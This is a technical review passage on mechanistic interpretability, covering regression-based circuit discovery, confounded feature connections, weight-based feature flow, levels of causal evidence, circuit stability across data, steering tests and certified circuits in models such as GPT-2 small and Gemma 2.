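To test CircuitLasso on connections between learned features, the researchers recorded GPT-2 small's activations on 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. They trained a classifier to predict these marks from the last layer's features, then traced its most important features back through earlier layers. One path follows a feature for words ending in "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12, narrowing to "himself" alone in layer 11.

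The classifier at the end of these paths is weak, with an accuracy of 95.7 per cent on the training sentences but only 72.8 per cent on new ones. A penalty strong enough to remove nearly all its coefficients still gave 69.1 per cent, so many of them probably reflect chance patterns in the training sentences. About 4,600 features, or 14 per cent, had coefficients above 0.41 in absolute value, so the published diagram shows only a small selection. The researchers chose its paths partly because people can interpret them.

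They then checked whether the selected features and connections mattered. Removing features from GPT-2 small itself gave results comparable to SHIFT's. But they removed individual connections by setting coefficients to zero in the regression. This shows which connections the regression relies on, and GPT-2 may use different ones.

They don't claim that these patterns hold for larger models. They tested feature selection on Gemma 2 9B, but traced full circuits only in GPT-2 small.

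### Arrows without effects

Regression can draw a strong arrow between two features that don't affect each other. Suppose an early signal U drives both feature A in layer 5 and feature B in layer 6:

A = U + e₁, B = U + e₂

U has a variance of 1, and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated influences with a variance of 0.25 each. If no recorded feature represents U, the regression of B on A gives a coefficient of

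cov(A, B) / var(A) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

Yet setting A to any value leaves B unchanged. The two features are related because they share a common cause, just as smoking causes both stained fingers and lung disease. Recording more prompts only makes the misleading estimate of 0.8 more precise.

If we record U exactly and include it in the regression, the coefficient of A falls to zero. But if the dictionary represents U with an error that also has a variance of 0.25, A and the imperfect copy of U each get a coefficient of 0.44, so the false arrow is weaker but still there. Sparse autoencoders always miss part of the activation, so this problem is hard to avoid.

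Yin and colleagues acknowledge that causal sufficiency holds only approximately and that the weights are not exact causal effects. They argue that the result is still a "conservative map" of the strongest dependencies, because the penalty removes weak ones whatever their origin. This is true of weak false arrows, but in this example a penalty large enough to remove the arrow from A to B would also remove every real connection of the same strength.

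Their own circuit contains a false arrow, from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. They attribute it to sentences that contain both concepts, such as "He said that himself was hungry." GPT-2's attention carries information only from earlier words to later ones, so a signal at "hungry" cannot affect the feature at "himself". But averaging over tokens discards word order and leaves only the fact that both features were active in the same sentence.

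They also describe an arrow from eating to hunger as anti-causal, because people normally get hungry before they eat. This confuses causes in the world with causes in the model. A language model can easily infer hunger from a mention of eating, so the arrow may be correct. Only intervening on the eating feature can show whether it is.

### Changes that never occur in the recordings

Some effects of changing an activation can't be inferred from recorded activations. Suppose a model has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ equals 1 on every recorded prompt. The output functions h₁ and h₁ + 100(h₂ − 1) then fit the recordings equally well. Setting h₂ to zero has no effect under the first and lowers the output by 100 under the second.

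*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If an intervention moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which the recordings don't vary, no statistic calculated from the recordings can determine the size or sign of its effect. The result holds unless we know enough about the model's output function to rule out alternatives like the second one above. In the paper's experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so its recordings varied in at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical intervention fell outside those directions. Larger samples would cover more directions.

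They also show why regression can be wrong even when the recordings do vary. Let ρ be the change in the output that a regression predicts, and let α be the intervention's first-order effect, which attribution patching estimates. Then

ρ − α = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance term

The curvature term reflects the difference between the regression's slope across prompts and the model's average local slope. The omitted-variable term reflects the difference between what usually changes along with a feature and what the intervention changes. The covariance term matters when the intervention is larger on prompts where the model is more or less sensitive than usual, which can happen when we delete a rarely active feature. In the example of A and B, the omitted-variable term accounts for the whole error of 0.8, because U is 0.8 higher on average when A is one unit higher in the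 recordings, but intervening on A does not change U.

These errors were large in practice. Guo and colleagues compared gradients with a probe on four combinations of language model and dictionary. The probe was a linear regression of the output on one feature's activation at the last token. Gradients correctly predicted whether deleting a feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, while the probe did so in only 17 to 35 per cent. The probe may have scored low partly because it predicts no change for features that are active only at earlier tokens.

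The probe is simpler than CircuitLasso, which averages over all tokens and fits many features together, so the percentages don't measure CircuitLasso's errors. They are still evidence against using regression to choose features for interventions when gradients are available. Feature sets selected with gradients also had larger effects on new prompts than those selected with regression.

### Reading connections from the weights

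Researchers can avoid recordings by comparing the directions in which learned features write to the residual stream. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) take each feature at the end of a layer and find the feature with the highest cosine similarity in each of the previous layer's output, the attention output and the MLP output. A close match only in the previous layer's output suggests that the current layer passed the feature on unchanged. If the only close match is in the MLP output, the MLP probably created the feature. Linking the matches across layers gives a graph of how the feature develops.

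Comparing two dictionaries of 16,384 features takes about 268 million cosine similarities, which a graphics processor can calculate in less than a second. Laptev and colleagues then tested the matches in Gemma 2 2B by removing the earlier feature and checking whether the later one switched off. The closest match worked much better than a random choice among the five closest. Removing one feature had less effect when the later feature had several active predecessors, and the researchers also found signs of alternative routes through the model.

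The method assumes that causally connected features point in similar directions. In the Dallas example, the Dallas feature activates the Texas feature, but the two can point in quite different directions. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two features with low similarity to a third can also activate it together. Conversely, two similar features may never be active on the same token. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) adds that a learned direction can match a true feature exactly but never become active when that feature is present.

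Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, consider both the direction that activates a feature and the direction in which it writes. Multiplying the writing direction by the model's output weights shows which words the feature promotes. Multiplying it by the weights of an attention head in the next layer gives a query vector qᵢ, which describes what the feature makes a token look for, and a key vector kᵢ, which describes what makes the token attract attention. The potential for feature i to attend to feature j is

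sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √(length of the vectors)

They tested these predictions by deleting features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing a feature that the weights linked to a coherent group of words changed the logit of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a comparable feature without such a group changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. Removing features with a predicted role in attention changed the relevant attention patterns far more than removing comparable features.

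This is better evidence than similarity alone, because the interventions could have contradicted the predictions. But Liu and Deng tested each feature on the prompt that activated it most, so the effects may be much smaller on ordinary text. Only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models met their criteria for a coherent group of words. The calculation covers only the next layer's attention and underestimates the importance of features that share a role. It also normalises each feature separately, whereas the model normalises their sum, but this had little effect on the ranking of features.

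### Screening first, testing second

Regression can also supply a shortlist of connections to test by intervention. If the shortlist has 5,000 connections between two layers, testing them on 100 pairs of prompts takes 500,000 runs, or about eight minutes at 1,000 runs per second. Testing every connection between active features takes about seven hours.

Gradients are faster still, because one backward pass from a later feature estimates all the connections into that feature. For 500 active later features on each of 100 prompts, this takes about as long as 100,000 forward passes, or 100 seconds. Regression therefore saves little time on a single behaviour, but it needs no matched pairs of prompts, and one set of recordings can help answer many later questions.

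The interventions would correct some of the regression's errors but not others:

| Error in the regression | Do tests of the proposed connections correct it? |
|---|---|
| An arrow between two effects of an omitted cause | yes |
| A coefficient of the wrong size or sign | yes |
| No arrow from either of two features that matter only when exactly one is active | no |
| No arrow from a feature that never varies in the recordings | no |
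| An arrow from only one of two nearly identical features | no |
| No arrow from a backup that is normally inactive | no |

On the synthetic InterpBench tasks, missed connections made up 81 per cent of CircuitLasso's errors. Even if interventions removed every false connection it selected and kept every true one, the average number of errors would fall only from about 2.35 to 1.90. The same perfect test would leave an average of 1.65 errors in EAP-IG's gradient-based selections, so gradients are the better first stage on these tasks.

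Researchers can recover some of the missed connections by weakening the penalty or by adding candidates from gradients and weights. They can also test a random sample of the rejected connections. If none of 300 has an effect, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the rejected connections do. But 500 active features in each of two layers form 250,000 possible connections, so nearly 2,500 could still have been missed.

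## How can a selected set be shown to be the right explanation?

An intervention can confirm that a shortlisted component affects the output, but researchers usually want to claim more, for example that a set of components is the mechanism behind a behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such claims often go beyond the evidence. They compare claims with evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question.

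### Three levels of causal question

Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Researchers have found activations that seem to be connected with refusal.

| Level | Question | Evidence needed | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations help to predict whether the model refuses? | recordings of activations and answers | whether the model uses them to refuse |
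| Intervention | Does setting them to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? | experiments on a set of prompts | whether this is the usual or only mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, which change would have made it refuse? | the same run with only that change, and a rule for what stays fixed | whether the change would work on other prompts |

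Evidence at one level does not answer questions at the next. For example, the "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 small was strongly associated with the model's failures, but removing it did not prevent them.

A researcher can test a counterfactual claim about a single prompt by running the model twice on it and changing one activation in the second run. This is impossible with a patient, whom nobody can observe both with and without a history of smoking. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for single prompts. It is still difficult to decide what to hold fixed. If backup heads take over when we remove an attention head, whether the model would have failed without that head depends on whether we let them take over.

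They ask researchers to state three things with every claim:

1. The target quantity, or estimand, which is the number that would answer the question if we could measure it exactly.
2. The interventions that define this quantity.
3. The alternatives that the evidence leaves open, which are all the hypotheses that would have produced the same results.

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examines a learned feature in Gemma 2 2B to which we can apply this. The feature tends to be active when a question names a film, song, city or basketball player that the model has little information about. Earlier researchers found that adding a large amount of the feature makes the model decline to answer. That result does not by itself show that the model uses the feature to determine whether it has enough information to answer.

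That claim concerns how much less often the model would decline to answer if the feature had the value it takes for familiar names. Swapping the feature's values between questions about familiar and unfamiliar names measures this. Adding a large amount of the feature measures something else and leaves at least three alternatives open: the feature may track unfamiliar names without affecting the answer, it may be one of several carriers of the same signal, or it may change the model's behaviour only when someone pushes it unusually far.

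In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That share depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", because few papers stated a target quantity.

### Is success in use enough?

Some researchers reply that an explanation only has to be useful. Joshi and colleagues attribute one version of this view to Nanda and colleagues (2025), in which researchers choose a measurable task where success would mean progress towards the real goal, then judge methods by their results on that task. SHIFT fits this approach well. Results on the balanced test set were enough to show that it had removed a classifier's reliance on gender, without proof that the 55 deleted features were the only possible choice.

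Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task supports conclusions about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the goal. They cite edits to a model's factual knowledge that stopped working when someone paraphrased the question, and classifiers built on learned features that failed on new kinds of data.

The disagreement matters less when the test covers the conditions of use, as it did for SHIFT. But an auditor looking for rare harmful behaviour does not know what conditions trigger it, so the auditor cannot test them directly and needs an explanation that is right about untested cases.

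### Several explanations can pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They first tested every sub-network with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that still gave the right answers. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these sub-networks as logic gates that matched the recorded activations. They found an average of 536 readings per sub-network, or about 45,500 in total.

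Next they worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the network. Exclusive or has several possible algorithms, including these two:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two algorithms give the same answers but calculate different intermediate results. For each algorithm, the researchers searched for groups of neurons that could represent these results, and tested each match by copying values between runs. 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect score under intervention did not settle which algorithm the network used.

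The counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because a circuit with an unnecessary neuron counts separately from the same circuit without it. But keeping only the simplest candidates still left more than one.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, although the benefit levelled off after about four gates.

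It is unclear what this implies for language models, whose circuits nobody can list. Large models use the same neurons for many tasks, which may rule out some explanations, but they also have backup components, which add others.

For prediction or control, having several valid explanations may not matter. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but predict the same motions. An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour can likewise use any set of components whose removal reliably does so. The choice matters when the explanations give different predictions for an untested case, such as how the model will behave after further training.

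How precisely the directions must be identified also depends on the intervention. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require finding only the right group of directions, even if concepts are mixed within it, whereas editing a piece of knowledge requires finding the individual directions.

Some properties of a network are uniquely determined but not necessarily easy to interpret. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) treat a transformer's layers as steps in time and use a matrix to describe the change from one layer to the next. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the matrix's eigenvalues can be recovered from M samples with an error of order 1/√M. But in the John and Mary task, the corresponding directions were worse at predicting the effects of removals than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most.

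### Do circuits survive a change of data?

Several good circuits may exist, and small changes in the data can determine which one a search returns. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the connections E₁ and E₂ of two circuits by

overlap = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

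If each circuit has 100 connections, an overlap of 0.56 means they share about 72, and an overlap of 0.80 means they share about 89.

| Change to the data | Mean overlap | Prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| Drawing new prompts from a similar source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling did more damage than paraphrasing, perhaps partly because the researchers resampled with replacement, so each new dataset contained only about 63 per cent of the original prompts, some of them several times. The rows also cover different tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement.

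Part of the variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection often varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. EAP's gradient estimates varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

The search settings also affected which circuit was found. On the larger-number task, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Both circuits matched the full model on about 80 per cent of prompts, but based on the published overlap, they shared only three connections.

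Some of the other circuits matched the full model too poorly to be much use for judging stability. For the John and Mary task in the same model, the circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Seth and colleagues, by contrast, report highly stable circuits across resampled data for the same family of methods. Their toolkit ranks components or neurons instead of connections, which may explain part of the difference.

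Scores from different papers are not directly comparable either. Seth and colleagues point out that each group's software usually fixes its own replacement value for removed components, and that this choice can reverse the ranking of search methods.

A larger change to the prompts can make a circuit fail altogether. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter but keeping the rule that determines the right answer. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit containing 5 per cent of the model's connections, then tested it on other variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the estimated chance variation.

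| Task, in up to three models | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary sentences | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Saying which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs of John and Mary variants transferred in only one direction, and one transferred in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

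One-way transfer does not prove that the model uses different mechanisms. A circuit for sentences with three people, for instance, might contain everything the model needs for sentences with two. The seven failures in both directions are better evidence for separate mechanisms.

Circuit faithfulness cannot reveal that a circuit mixes mechanisms from different tasks. When Rai and colleagues combined equal numbers of addition and box prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the search returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found separately for each task scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks but −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's. Fifteen per cent of the mixed circuit's connections came only from the addition circuit, and 55 per cent came only from the box circuit. A researcher who did not know about the two tasks could easily have described the mixed circuit as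 one mechanism.

### Steering a model is not the same as finding what it uses

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Che and Li repeated the published steering experiment with the feature for unfamiliar names. The share of 400 questions that the model declined to answer rose from 33 to 79 per cent. The vector they added was about twice as long as the original activation.

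They then set the feature at the last token of the name to a value near the top of its natural range. The share rose by only 1.5 points, which is within chance variation. Setting the feature at the same token to the much higher value that steering had reached raised the share by 12 points. Leaving the natural range therefore accounts for 10.5 points. Most of the rest of the 46 points probably comes from the published method's changes to later tokens.

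A large push can trigger computations that the feature never affects at its ordinary values. Che and Li therefore propose three tests that use only values from real prompts:

- Installation copies the feature's value from a question about an unfamiliar name into a matched question about a familiar one.
- Removal copies the value in the opposite direction.
- Rescue changes an earlier part of the model so that both the feature and the behaviour change, then restores only the feature.

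The installation and removal scores measure each effect as a fraction of the natural difference. Suppose the model declines 20 per cent of questions about familiar names and 50 per cent of those about unfamiliar ones, a natural difference of 30 points. If installation raises the 20 per cent to 26 per cent, its score is 6/30 = 0.2. The rescue score is the fraction of the earlier change that is reversed by restoring the feature.

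| What the researchers changed | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for subject–verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Direction separating familiar from unfamiliar names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Direction separating familiar from unfamiliar names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Feature for unfamiliar names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
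| Feature for familiar names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

The agreement features, which Marks and colleagues had labelled, pass all three tests. This is good evidence that Pythia-70M uses them, and shows that learned features can meet the standard. The feature for unfamiliar names can control Gemma's behaviour, but these results give little reason to think the model normally relies on it.

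They do not rule it out either. The Gemma tests used only 148 pairs of questions, and neither of the two single features had any effect that differed reliably from zero. Other components may also compensate when a feature is removed. In a separate test, removing a refusal direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by only 6 points, but removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

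The result also depends on how the researcher sets a feature's value. A second method of setting the agreement features matched the requested values more closely, but it lowered the installation score from 0.95 to 0.80 and the rescue score from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers take the whole activation as input, and the two methods change other parts of it differently.

### Tests that rule out alternatives

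Suppose a researcher has used EAP-IG on 100 pairs of prompts to find a circuit in GPT-2 small. At 1,000 forward passes per second, the search takes about two seconds. The following tests are also affordable:

| Test | What a pass establishes | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Run the circuit on 1,000 new pairs of prompts | the circuit is not limited to the prompts used to find it | 3 seconds |
| Compare it with 1,000 random circuits of the same size on 100 prompts | the selection does better than chance | 2 minutes |
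| Remove the whole circuit from the model on 1,000 prompts | the model needs at least part of it | 1 second |
| Repeat the search on 100 resampled datasets | the selection does not depend on a few prompts | 3 minutes |

Testing the circuit again takes little computing time, though larger models need more. Writing good new prompts takes more work. They should include variants of the task, as in the experiments of Rai and colleagues, because new sentences from the same template share its peculiarities. New interventions also matter. If the search swapped activations between prompts, the researcher can replace the activations outside the circuit with average values and check whether the circuit still works.

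The sample size limits how precisely such a test can measure agreement. If a circuit agrees with the model on 95 of 100 new prompts, the true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be from 89 to 98 per cent. With 950 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 94 to 96 per cent.

Random circuits are a useful comparison only if they could plausibly perform well. A few hundred connections drawn at random from the whole model rarely form a path from input to output, so almost any search will find a better circuit. A stricter comparison uses random circuits with the same number of connections in each layer as the selected circuit, or random features with activity similar to that of the selected ones.

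Comparing a method with a random baseline can change the conclusion. Rai and colleagues proposed grouping prompts by their attribution scores before searching for circuits, so that each group has its own mechanism. This grouping kept the two variants apart in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had transferred to the other. On the other pairs, the resulting circuits did not separate the variants consistently better than circuits from random groups of prompts.

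The usual test of circuit faithfulness keeps only the circuit to show whether it is sufficient. Joint removal complements this test by showing whether the model can still perform the task without the circuit. A circuit that passes both tests may still have an alternative that shares some of its components. Researchers can look for one by excluding parts of the circuit and repeating the search.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 when the search is repeated on at least 100 resampled datasets. They also mention hypothesis tests by Shi and colleagues (2024), which assess the faithfulness of one fixed circuit. Such a test can put an error rate on the claim that this circuit works, but it does not show whether another sample would have produced a different circuit.

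### What a stability certificate guarantees

The method in *Certified Circuits* turns repeated searches into a mathematical guarantee. It works as follows:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each component or connection.
3. Keep those whose selection rate exceeds a threshold τ, with a margin for sampling error. Leave out the rest, including any on which the searches disagree.

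In the standard setting for images, p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95. Each example then appears in 40 per cent of the reduced datasets, so replacing it can affect at most 40 per cent of the searches. A component with a selection rate above 95 per cent therefore stays above 55 per cent. With r changes to the dataset, the share of searches that none of them can affect is pʳ. The component keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5, which gives

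r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

In the standard setting, r is 1, so the guarantee covers adding, deleting or replacing a single example. It holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. The paper describes the certified circuit as unchanged after such an edit, but the formula ensures only that each member's rate stays above 50 per cent. A member whose rate fell from 96 to 56 per cent would miss the threshold in a new certification.

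Deleting more prompts strengthens the guarantee. With p = 0.99, the guarantee covers 59 changes, but a dataset of 100 prompts would leave only about one for each search, so this setting requires thousands of prompts.

The 1,000 searches take about 2.4 times as long as one, because methods such as EAP-IG can calculate the scores for each prompt once and average them over different subsets. ACDC would save much less time, since each of its tests depends on what it has already removed.

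In GPT-2 small, certified circuits reached full accuracy on the larger-number task with 1 per cent of the connections, compared with 4 per cent for ordinary EAP-IG. On the John and Mary task, they needed 13 per cent instead of 30 per cent, but 13 per cent is still about 4,200 connections, far too many for a person to study.

The results for image classifiers are less impressive than they look. On a set of difficult photographs, certified circuits identified 94 per cent correctly, ordinary circuits 60 per cent and the full model 7 per cent. But the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. And because the full model misclassified most of these photographs, a circuit that explained its behaviour would do the same.

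A certificate can also exclude real causes. If two components are interchangeable and each search picks one at random, both have a selection rate of about 50 per cent and the certified circuit contains neither.

Stability also does not show that a selected component is relevant to the task. In the SHIFT experiment, gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data. Deleting examples at random would not change this, so a search would keep selecting the gender features and the method would certify them as stable.
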